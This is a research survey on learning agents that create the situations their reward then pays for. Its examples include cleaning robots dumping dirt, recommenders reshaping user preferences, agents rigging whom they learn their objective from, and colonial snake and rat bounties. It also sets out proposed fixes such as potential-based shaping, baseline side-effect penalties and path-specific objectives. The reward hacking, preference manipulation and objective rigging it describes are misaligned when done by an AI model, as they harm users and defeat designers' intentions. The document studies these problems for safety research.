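# Learning agents that manufacture the opportunities they are rewarded for exploiting

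## What it means for an agent to manufacture its opportunities

A learning agent manufactures an opportunity when it creates a situation that its scoring rule then rewards it for dealing with. The usual example in artificial intelligence is a cleaning robot. Suppose it gets a point for every mess it clears. When it runs out of messes, it can earn more points by tipping over a bin and sweeping up the contents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes in a single sentence that such a robot "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward".

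The idea is older than that paper. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) described an agent that vacuums a floor and proposed a natural-looking measure of its success, the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warned in a footnote that some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition of the chapter, the agent instead dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again. In both editions they preferred to measure how clean the floor is, and in the 1995 footnote they explained that designers don't always do this because weighing dirt is easier.

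Other kinds of agents can do the same thing. A trading agent can push up the price of an asset it holds. A recommender system can change users' tastes through the articles or videos it shows them, and then satisfy those tastes. A language model that writes its own practice problems can write ones that score well but teach it nothing.

### The basic terms

In this report, an *agent* is any system that chooses actions and was trained or built to score well on some measure. The *objective* is the rule that turns what happens into a score, and a *reward* is the score at one step. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Many of the agents in this report learn by reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as repeated trial and error in which the agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy towards whatever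 brings in the most reward over time.

An agent can learn to do this without planning to cheat. If a robot knocks over a bin by accident and then gets three points for sweeping up, training makes the whole sequence more likely, including knocking over the bin.

An agent gains from manufacturing an opportunity only if its score counts enough future steps. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that the score counts. Tipping over the bin earns no points until the agent sweeps up. An agent that counts the next twenty steps therefore gains by tipping the bin, while a *myopic* agent, which counts only the present step, does not.

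A *manufactured opportunity* is a rewardable situation that the agent brought about, where the gain comes from that change. Both conditions are necessary. A robot that waits by the door for people with muddy boots profits from messes but fails the first condition because it hasn't made any. A robot that tracks mud across the office on its way to a spill has made a mess, but if its score depends on how clean the floor is, it fails the second condition because wiping up the mud only restores the score it had before.

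### Tampering with the score, and flaws that were already there

*Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. It usually covers manufactured opportunities, along with two kinds of behavior that are easily confused with them.

An agent may alter the score itself. Amodei and colleagues point out that even an abstract score must be computed in something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent able to act broadly enough on its environment could tamper with it. A board-game program, for example, might interfere with the sensor that counts its points. Researchers call this *wireheading* or reward tampering.

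An agent may instead exploit a flaw that existed before it acted. Amodei and colleagues imagine a buffer overflow, a common programming bug, in the code that computes the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. The rule had rewarded height rather than stacking from the start, so the arm did not have to create the flaw it exploited.

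The robot with the bin does neither of these things. The ten messes and ten clean-ups in its log are real, so better sensors wouldn't help and there is no bug to patch. The problem is where the messes came from, which a count of clean-ups doesn't record. An agent can also do well by preventing situations instead of creating them. The textbook section *Social Impact* mentions a delivery robot whose goal is to have no unfulfilled tasks, and which hides so that nobody can give it any.

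Manufacturing is hard to distinguish from tampering when people's preferences are the measure of success. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a hypothetical traffic system that serves its users' preferences. It can score well by giving useful directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach, and they see "no clear distinction" between the two. They classify the nudging as reward tampering, on the grounds that a preference in someone's head is a physical copy of the objective. It could equally be called manufacturing, since the system produces a real desire to go somewhere easier to reach, and the users do get there. The right label depends on whether users' preferences count as part of the measure or part of the world being measured. This report covers such cases under either label.

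### Auto-induced distributional shift

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The paper starts from a recommender whose objective is to predict what users will click. The recommender can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

As an example of the second route, suppose half the users have narrow interests, and the system predicts their clicks correctly 90 per cent of the time. The other half have wide interests, and the system is right about them 60 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is 75 per cent. If the system's choice of articles bores the second group into leaving, accuracy rises to 90 per cent, even though the system is no better at predicting any user's clicks.

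Machine learning normally assumes that the examples a system encounters are drawn independently from a fixed pool, which rules out the second route. *Distributional shift* is any change in the pool, and *auto-induced distributional shift* is the part caused by the system's own behaviour. When a crash-prediction system trained on summer data encounters its first snowy road, the shift is not auto-induced, because the system didn't cause the snow. Krueger and colleagues separate two forms of auto-induced shift that matter for recommenders. The mix of users can change, as when an outlet's inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderate ones. The same users can also come to click on different things, as when exposure to a fake news story makes it seem more accurate.

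Auto-induced shift is a broader concept than manufactured opportunity, because the system need not gain from the change. In one medical example, a model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk from pneumonia. Their risk was lower because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If a hospital relaxed their care because of the model, it would change the outcomes the model predicts, harming the patients and making the predictions worse. The shift can also reinforce itself without anyone directing it. Amodei and colleagues describe an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type, so an ad that briefly gets many clicks becomes more prominent, gets more clicks and ends up permanently dominant.

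### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish, in stages, between whether a system could gain from changing its users and whether it will change them. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

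The recommender has an incentive to drive away users who are harder to predict as soon as some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. A myopic training method can hide this incentive because it adjusts the system after each prediction without accounting for how that prediction changed the later audience. If an engineer instead trains twenty copies side by side and periodically replaces the least accurate with duplicates of the most accurate, a copy that happened to lose its hard-to-predict users will look accurate and get duplicated. This procedure can reveal the incentive even though the objective is unchanged and each copy is still myopic. Krueger and colleagues found this effect in simulations. Even then, the system may not pursue the incentive, because working out which articles drive people away may be too hard or some other way of raising accuracy may work better.

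This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A recommender that doesn't change its users may have no incentive to, its training may hide the incentive, or it may not have learned how yet. These cases look the same from outside, but the last two are much more worrying, because a larger model or a new training method could lead the recommender to start changing its users.

### When changing the world is the job

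An objective can't rule out manufactured opportunities simply by penalizing changes to the world, because legitimate tasks such as cleaning a floor also change it. Krueger and colleagues note that designers in reinforcement learning typically want the agent to improve its score by altering its surroundings.

Their clearest case is an alarm that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen. The alarm has then made its own predictions false and shifted its own data, which is what people bought it to do. A manufacturer who scored the alarm on how often its warnings came true would reward warnings that arrive too late to help.

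Teaching is harder to classify. Russell and Norvig's 1995 list of example agents includes an interactive English tutor whose goal is to maximise the student's score on a test. The tutor can only do its job by changing the student. It can teach English, or it can drill whatever the test asks. If the measure is the average over a set of students, it can also discourage the weak ones until they drop out, which is the recommender's trick with the difficult users. All three raise the score, but most people would call only the first one teaching.

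Krueger and colleagues separate good changes from bad ones by whether they serve the system's intended goal. The alarm's effect is aligned with the goal of fewer collisions, whereas manipulating news readers is misaligned with the goal of better predicting the interests that existing users have. That seems right, but only someone who already knows what the system is for can make this judgment, because the objective as written includes only accuracy. Krueger and colleagues also resist rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences as they are, since they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They would often rather the system had no incentive to change preferences or to preserve them.

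Russell and Norvig's remedy for the vacuum agent, rewarding it for a clean floor, avoids these problems because everyone can agree beforehand on what a clean floor is, and the agent's work doesn't change that definition. It is much less obvious what the equivalent of a clean floor would be for a recommender or a tutor. The central question is whether an objective can distinguish finding value from manufacturing the conditions for it, given that an agent that teaches, invents or prevents accidents also changes the world in order to do well in it, and whether the answer still holds when the agent changes what people want.

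### Bounties on snakes and rats

People respond to badly chosen payments in the same way. The standard example is the "cobra effect", a name the economist Horst Siebert coined in 2001. In the story, usually set in Delhi, the British administration paid for dead cobras, residents bred cobras for the money, and the breeders released the snakes when the payments stopped.

The anecdote behind the term "cobra effect" is probably false. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces it to an 1873 newspaper item about the Madras bounty, which reported only that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras. The society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation that wants the term retired, searched newspapers and government records and found no contemporary documentation of a breeding operation and no prosecution. It did find an argument about incentives.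 In 1877 the Bombay government declined to raise its rewards because that would "put a premium on breeding them". Naturalists whom the government consulted in 1887 thought breeding in confinement "highly improbable". In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official, argued that breeding would never pay because the snakes take so long to grow. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, Bombay's officials feared that a higher bounty would make the incentive present, Fayrer thought it was absent, and the society found no documented case of anyone pursuing it.

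The naturalists knew of one practice that may have started the rumour. People collected snakes' eggs in the jungle, kept them until they hatched, and claimed the reward if the young were venomous. Most of those eggs would presumably have hatched anyway, so this isn't manufacturing. The naturalists thought the practice should be encouraged.

Hanoi's rat bounty is better documented. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), the historian describes finding a dossier in the French colonial archives with daily counts of rats killed in the city between spring and July 1902. The French authorities feared plague and paid about a cent for each tail delivered. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview with Franceschini, Vann again gives the counts, which were a few hundred a day at first, then commonly 7,000 to 14,000, and more than 20,000 on the highest day. After about three months,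 officials noticed live rats with no tails. They then discovered rat farms in the villages outside the city and a trade that brought in rats from all over Tonkin (northern Vietnam).

The farms are the clearest case of manufactured opportunities. The smugglers did what Russell and Norvig's first vacuum agent does when it carries in dirt from outside. Cutting off a rat's tail and letting the rat go is closer to falsifying the count, because the city was paying for dead rats. But a released rat could also breed and so add to the supply of tails. The dossier doesn't contain this explanation. Vann pieced the story together over many years from other archives, memoirs and medical records. It's impossible to tell from the daily totals how many tails came from farms.

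### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish that an incentive is present under stated assumptions, and sometimes that no objective of a certain form avoids it, but not that any actual system will act on it. A simulation shows a learner finding the incentive and acting on it, but in a world where the researcher has built in the effect. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this about their simulated news readers, whose interests shift "by construction". Training experiments with working models are less artificial and show what a particular training method brings out, though often on tasks the researchers built for the purpose. Only studies of real users can show whether people change as the simulations assume, and those studies have to separate the system's influence from everything else in people's lives. Case reports prove that something has happened at least once, but they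 are poor evidence of how often, because people write down what surprised them. Dharna and colleagues, for example, collected 26 such accounts, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved, and chose them for being unexpected.

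## Theory: objectives meant to withhold reward for manufactured gains

Researchers have proposed three main ways to write an objective so that an agent gains nothing by manufacturing its own opportunities. The first rewards the condition of the world instead of events such as clean-ups. The second compares the world with how it would have been without the agent. The third computes the score as if the agent's actions had no effect on some protected part of the world, such as what users like. Each works on some examples, and each depends on a judgment the designer must make beforehand.

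### Paying for a clean floor

In a spotless office, a robot that earns one point for each mess it cleans up can tip over a bin, sweep up, and earn a point every two steps. Objectives usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a point one step away is worth 0.9 now, and a point three steps away is worth 0.729. A robot that tips and sweeps forever therefore earns a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.729 + … , or about 4.7 points.

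One way to remove this gain is to give every state a number, its *potential*, written Φ (phi), and to pay the robot for changes in potential. Let the potential be minus the number of messes, so that it is 0 for a clean floor and −1 for a floor with one mess. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Tipping the bin takes the potential from 0 to −1, so F is 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9. Sweeping up returns the potential to 0, so F is 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1. Because the sweeping comes one step later, the 1 is discounted to 0.9, which cancels the −0.9 from tipping. In general, dumping at step t lowers the discounted return by γ^(t+1), and cleaning one step later raises it by the same amount.

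Waiting before sweeping doesn't increase the robot's total reward. While the mess lies there, the robot receives 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 at every step, which seems to reward leaving it. But a robot that tips the bin, waits one step and then sweeps gets −0.9, 0.09 and 0.81 after discounting, which again adds up to zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that single steps around a loop can carry positive reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the intermediate terms cancel. Over an endless run only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the agent's starting state.

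Because of the same cancellation, F alone gives the robot no reason to clean. If it starts with one mess on the floor and sweeps it up at once, it gets 1. If it does nothing, it gets 0.1 at every step forever, and the discounted total is also 1. The designer still needs an ordinary reward for cleanliness, such as a penalty of 0.1 per step for each mess left on the floor. Adding that penalty to F gives Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the robot gets plus one for each mess removed and minus one for each mess added.

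| What the robot does (γ = 0.9) | One point per clean-up | F alone | Net messes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips a bin, then sweeps up | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Sweeps up a visitor's mess at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves a visitor's mess forever | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last column ranks the three as an office manager would. It puts Russell and Norvig's advice about the vacuum agent into numbers.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

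Potentials come from work on *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap, it rode away from the goal without penalty, then earned reward for covering the distance it had just created.

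Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a bicycle moving along a short row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can collect more reward by repeating this than by reaching the goal. Suppose the designer instead gives each position a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, and adds the change in potential to the reward. A step back then loses the 3 that the step forward gained, so going forward and back gives −2, the same as without the bonus.

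Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever values the designer chooses for Φ. They also proved a converse: any other addition, except one that only rescales the original reward, may make a worse policy look best, and the designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the environment. The first result holds because the added reward lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

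This theorem guarantees that the added reward, F, will neither create a profitable loop nor remove an existing one. If the original objective gives a point per clean-up, the best policy is to tip over bins, and that remains the best policy after F is added. The loop earns 0.9 from the original reward and 0 from F. To fix the robot, the designer has to replace the point per clean-up.

Bahrpeyma recounts a 2003 proof by Wiewiora that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of values, adding the reward F is equivalent to using Φ as the learner's initial guesses. Under the usual rules for choosing actions, a learner given F and a learner started with Φ behave identically. Better initial guesses can speed up learning a great deal, but they don't change the learner's objective.

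*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the theorem for that purpose. A model that interprets images estimates how close a robot is to its goal, and the estimate serves as the potential. The ranking of policies stays the same even if the estimates are wrong and, according to the paper, even if they change during training. Bahrpeyma's conditions for changing estimates are narrower. Each step has to use the first state's potential as it was when the agent left that state, and the next state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. Many modern methods store experience and learn from it again later. If such a method updates only one of the two potentials, the terms no longer cancel.

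The guarantee can also fail in tasks that end. The designer must set the potential of every final state to zero, or else the leftover term depends on where the agent finished. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into potential form, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy.

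Many designers don't use potentials at all. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observed that most successes in robotics had relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes the same about rewards that language models write for other agents. It distinguishes bonuses that an agent can collect only once, for reaching a milestone, from bonuses that recur at every step. The first kind may still change which route the agent prefers, while the second can reward the agent for putting off finishing.

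A related problem arises when a second model scores each step of a language model's reasoning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that adding up the step scores is a primary cause of reward hacking in this setting, and that using the lowest score instead substantially reduces it. If every plausible step scores 0.8, ten steps add up to 8, so the model can increase its reward by padding its argument. If the reward is the lowest score, it stays at 0.8 when the model adds nine more such steps. Using the lowest score therefore removes the reward for producing extra steps, but it doesn't help if the scoring model overrates bad ones.

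A reward based on states depends on the condition of the floor and not on who changed it, and no choice of γ or Φ removes this limitation. A robot that loses a point for each new mess scores higher if it locks the door to keep out visitors with muddy boots. To discourage that, a designer needs a way to distinguish the robot's effects from everything else that happens in the office.

### Comparing with a baseline

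In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues studied penalties for disrupting the environment. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the current state deviates from a *baseline* state and β sets the weight of the penalty. The agent can still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it is discouraged from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

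The main measure of deviation is *relative reachability*, which compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state from its current state and from the baseline. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states. Pushing a box into a corner incurs a larger penalty than pushing it along a wall, because it makes more arrangements permanently unreachable.

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, which works if only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world with a sushi restaurant to show what happens otherwise. A dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. But once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, behaviour they call *interference*.

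The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to prevent that. This baseline can also discourage the robot from locking out visitors, since they would have come in if the robot had done nothing. But it can give an agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for, which is called *offsetting*. In another grid world, a vase is heading for the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so every further step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can end the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its 50 points.

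The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Turner and colleagues had proposed, compares the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is safely off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has nothing to undo.

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination and rescaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the unwanted one. In the sushi world, agents trained with relative reachability scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. In the vase world, agents with the inaction baseline scored 0 when the measure counted delays in reaching a state as well as permanent losses. The stepwise baseline worked with every measure they tried. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the penalties that led to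 scores of 0 had caused the behaviour they were supposed to prevent.

The test worlds were tiny, and the experimenters chose β separately for each case, trying values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping whichever scored best on a measure of true performance that the agent couldn't see. Nobody has such a measure for a real office. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the penalty's weight during operation, with formal guarantees on how often the agent violates the limits. It builds on *attainable utility preservation*, a related penalty from Turner and colleagues that measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. The stepwise baseline has remained in use, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it after comparing the same three baselines.

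### Delayed messes and round trips

An agent could exploit a weakness in the stepwise baseline to manufacture opportunities. Suppose the cleaning robot balances a bin on the edge of a desk so that it falls ten minutes later. Nothing has spilled when the robot does this. By the time the bin falls, it would have fallen even if the robot had skipped its latest action, so the baseline already includes the spill and the robot is not penalized. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem using the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt.

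In their solution, the designer simulates two futures after each action, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline, with the agent doing nothing more in either. The bin falls in the first but not in the second, so the robot is penalized as soon as it balances the bin. Turner and colleagues had compared the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step. Both methods need a model of the world good enough to predict when the bin will fall.

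A penalty for side effects may still not stop the robot from tipping over the bin to earn points for cleaning up. The version of relative reachability that counts only permanent losses does not penalise actions the agent can reverse. If the robot can always sweep the rubbish back into the bin, tipping the bin over puts no state out of reach, so the robot can keep doing it and earn a point each time. Measures that also penalise temporary changes do penalise the mess, but the designer has to set β high enough for the penalty to outweigh the point, and the same penalty may discourage ordinary cleaning.

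*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes these penalties, which use a baseline to measure how much an agent has changed its environment, from methods that use a baseline to judge how well the agent has done. The second use seems closer to what the office manager wants. The robot's score at each moment would be the number of messes that would have been on the floor without it, minus the number that are there. A robot that makes a mess and sweeps it up gets 0 − 0 = 0, and one that cleans up after a visitor gets 1 − 0 = 1.

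However, the incentive disappears because the new score depends on the state of the floor rather than on the number of clean-ups, not because of the subtraction. The robot can't affect what would have happened without it, so subtracting that number changes every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. The robot can still raise its score by locking out the visitor, since the floor then stays clean when it would have been dirty. An alarm that prevents a collision earns credit in the same way. Comparing an agent with inaction measures how much difference it made, but someone still has to decide which differences are good.

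### Who defines "doing nothing"

In a grid world, the agent has an action that does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that driving on a winding road has no equivalent, because a driver who does nothing crashes. If the baseline is a crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. They suggest following the road as a better default, but that rule applies only to driving, and they acknowledge that a general default is hard to define.

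A catastrophic default gives the agent even more credit when the baseline is a standard for judging performance. If the default is a crash, a driving agent could get credit for saving its passengers' lives every second it stays on the road.

Researchers have defined inaction differently. Armstrong and Levinstein took it to mean that nobody ever switched the system on. Krakovna and colleagues used an agent that is present but always chooses the empty action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites Kosoy's (2021) proposal for agents that can hand decisions to a person, in which the baseline is the performance of an agent that always does so. For a recommender, doing nothing might mean showing a blank page, posts in order of date, or whatever last year's system would have picked, and each of these would have left users with different tastes.

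If the party being judged can choose among these definitions, it can choose the most flattering one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risk of an agent's actions as an insurer would, addresses this by having the parties agree by contract on the baseline, or "null action", for each situation in advance. The operator then can't see the price first and pick a baseline that lowers it. However, the parties can still agree on a bad baseline.

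### Cutting the path from recommendation to preference

A recommender can manufacture gains by changing people's preferences. In a causal diagram, one arrow goes from the recommendation to the click, because readers can click only on what they see. Another goes from the recommendation to the reader's preferences, because what people see affects what they come to like. A third goes from those preferences to later clicks. The recommender can therefore affect clicks both directly and through preferences.

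Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed excluding from an agent's score whatever it gains by influencing *delicate* parts of the world. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it ought to be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. They wanted a recommender to have no reason to influence those beliefs at all, rather than be told which ones to encourage.

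Their test for such a reason comes from earlier work by Everitt and others. An agent can have an *instrumental control incentive* over something only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to its score. Their *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that follow permitted arrows. To compute it, the designer picks a default action, works out how the delicate part of the world would have developed under it, and scores the real action as if the delicate part had developed that way.

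Suppose a reader clicks on 40 per cent of gardening articles and 30 per cent of articles about a conspiracy theory. Seeing one conspiracy article raises the conspiracy rate to 80 per cent the next day, while seeing gardening articles changes nothing. Over two days, the expected number of clicks is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for gardening and 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 for the conspiracy theory, so an ordinary recommender shows the conspiracy theory. Under a path-specific objective with gardening as the default, a recommender scores the second day as if the reader's tastes had not changed. The conspiracy theory then scores only 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the recommender shows gardening.

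Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Under the path-specific objective, with the person's position as the delicate part, the agent plans as if the person will stay on the short route whatever it does. Pushing them therefore gains nothing, and the agent takes the long route. If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

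The agent therefore uses an opportunity that already exists but does not try to create one. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random one time in ten, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short way on purpose. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. The result also shows that the objective compares actions only from the present onwards, so an agent can profit from having opened the path even though it got no credit in advance for doing so.

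### No reason to change isn't a reason to preserve

An agent with no incentive to change people's preferences may change them anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows in the causal diagram leads from its decision through that outcome to its goal. Cutting the chain therefore removes the intention, but a recommender system's recommendations still affect the people who see them.

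Farquhar and colleagues tested the path-specific objective in the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see. Training with the path-specific objective made their preferences drift less than ordinary training did, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the system chose articles at random. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows users the topics they already like, and in this simulation that was enough to narrow their tastes.

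Removing the incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already live among competing attempts to persuade them. They add that this would fail if the articles that most interested people with a certain outlook also radicalised them. Proving stability remains an open problem, and they point out that several earlier proposals depend on it without mentioning it.

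A penalty with a baseline instead gives the agent a reason to keep things as they were. This protects the users of an unstable system, but it also gives the agent a reason to interfere again, even when good arguments would change people's minds. Krueger and colleagues wanted to allow such changes.

In practice, experiments can't generally measure an effect along one path when actions have consequences over many steps, because the designer would need to observe the world both with and without the change in preferences. Designers can calculate the effect in a simulator or approximate it with further assumptions. They also have to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues tried holding preferences fixed, assuming a natural rate of drift, and simulating a recommender that picks articles at random. The random recommender worked marginally better as a default than the other two, but using it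 still involves a choice about what counts as doing nothing.

The hardest choice is which paths to cut. If the designer of a collision alarm treats drivers' behaviour as delicate, the alarm has no incentive to sound. For the English tutor, cutting the path through the student's mind removes the incentive to teach as well as the incentive to drill, and leaving it open permits both. The method can stop an agent from using a particular means to its end, but the designer must still decide which means are legitimate. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate a complicated ethical decision.

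Some training methods choose which causal paths to cut based on when the effects occur instead of what they affect. *MONA* (2025), a form of approval-based training, removes the incentive to control any state after the current step.

### An agent that can choose whom to ask

The objective has been fixed so far, but many systems learn theirs from people while pursuing it. These systems can manufacture another kind of opportunity by steering what they learn towards an objective that is easier to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. The child will adopt whatever answer the first parent gives. Aiming to be a banker earns a reward of 10 and aiming to be a doctor earns 1, because banking is easier to succeed at.

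Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor". A child who wants the highest score asks the mother. The child already knows both answers, so it learns nothing by asking and chooses its own objective by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the objective it ends up with on average, across everything that might happen.

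A riggable process can make an agent give up reward for nothing. If asking the mother carries an extra one-point penalty, the child still asks her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father scores 1. Yet the penalty leaves the child worse off under both the banker and the doctor objectives. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, relabelling the objectives can produce a case in which the agent knowingly accepts less reward on all of them.

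An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as White or Black depending on a coin toss, and that wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that will make it want its opponent to win instead. Whether or not it presses the button, it has an even chance of wanting White to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent should press the button, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

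The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right objective depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions don't alter. Asking can then reveal the objective but not determine it. If the two parents always agree, the child's question is uninfluenceable, because either parent will report the same fact. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable.

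Armstrong and colleagues also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise whatever objective someone puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can put in an easy one itself. Now suppose they tell it to maximise the objective that someone *would have* put there if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put in its own objective, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would have been there. The agent then has no reason to forge the message or protect the envelope, just as a path-specific objective gives a recommender no reason to change tastes or preserve them.

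The experimenters tested the idea in a grid world with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The "counterfactual" agent pursued whatever career the mother would have named if it had walked straight to her, and the experimenters treated her answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
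|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother for an answer it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either career equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

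The second row is the most worrying. The agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but until it asked, its learning rule counted both careers as equally likely to be right, so it gained by not asking. The third row depends more on how the experimenters set up the problem. Asking the father is a mistake only because they made walking to the mother the default. If the default had been to visit the father, the same behaviour would have been correct. Making a learning process uninfluenceable prevents the agent from choosing its authority because the designer chooses it instead.

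Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a larger drawback. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. That makes it hard to let people correct a system whose objective turns out to be wrong. The approach also discards some of what people learn from the agent. For example, the mother might have said "doctor" but changed her answer to "banker" after the child mentioned that it faints at the sight of blood. A child that pursues what she would have said without that conversation still goes to medical school.

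## Philosophy: whether satisfying a want you created does any good

A company can advertise a product until people want it and then sell it to them. The customers get something they want, but they wouldn't have wanted it without the advertising. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether this leaves the customers better off. Their arguments apply to any agent that changes what people want and then satisfies the new wants.

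### Galbraith's squirrel and Hayek's novels

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, attacked the common argument that more goods should be produced because people want them. He thought this argument fails if production also creates the wants, because production then "only fills a void that it has itself created". He compared people who make the argument to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning.

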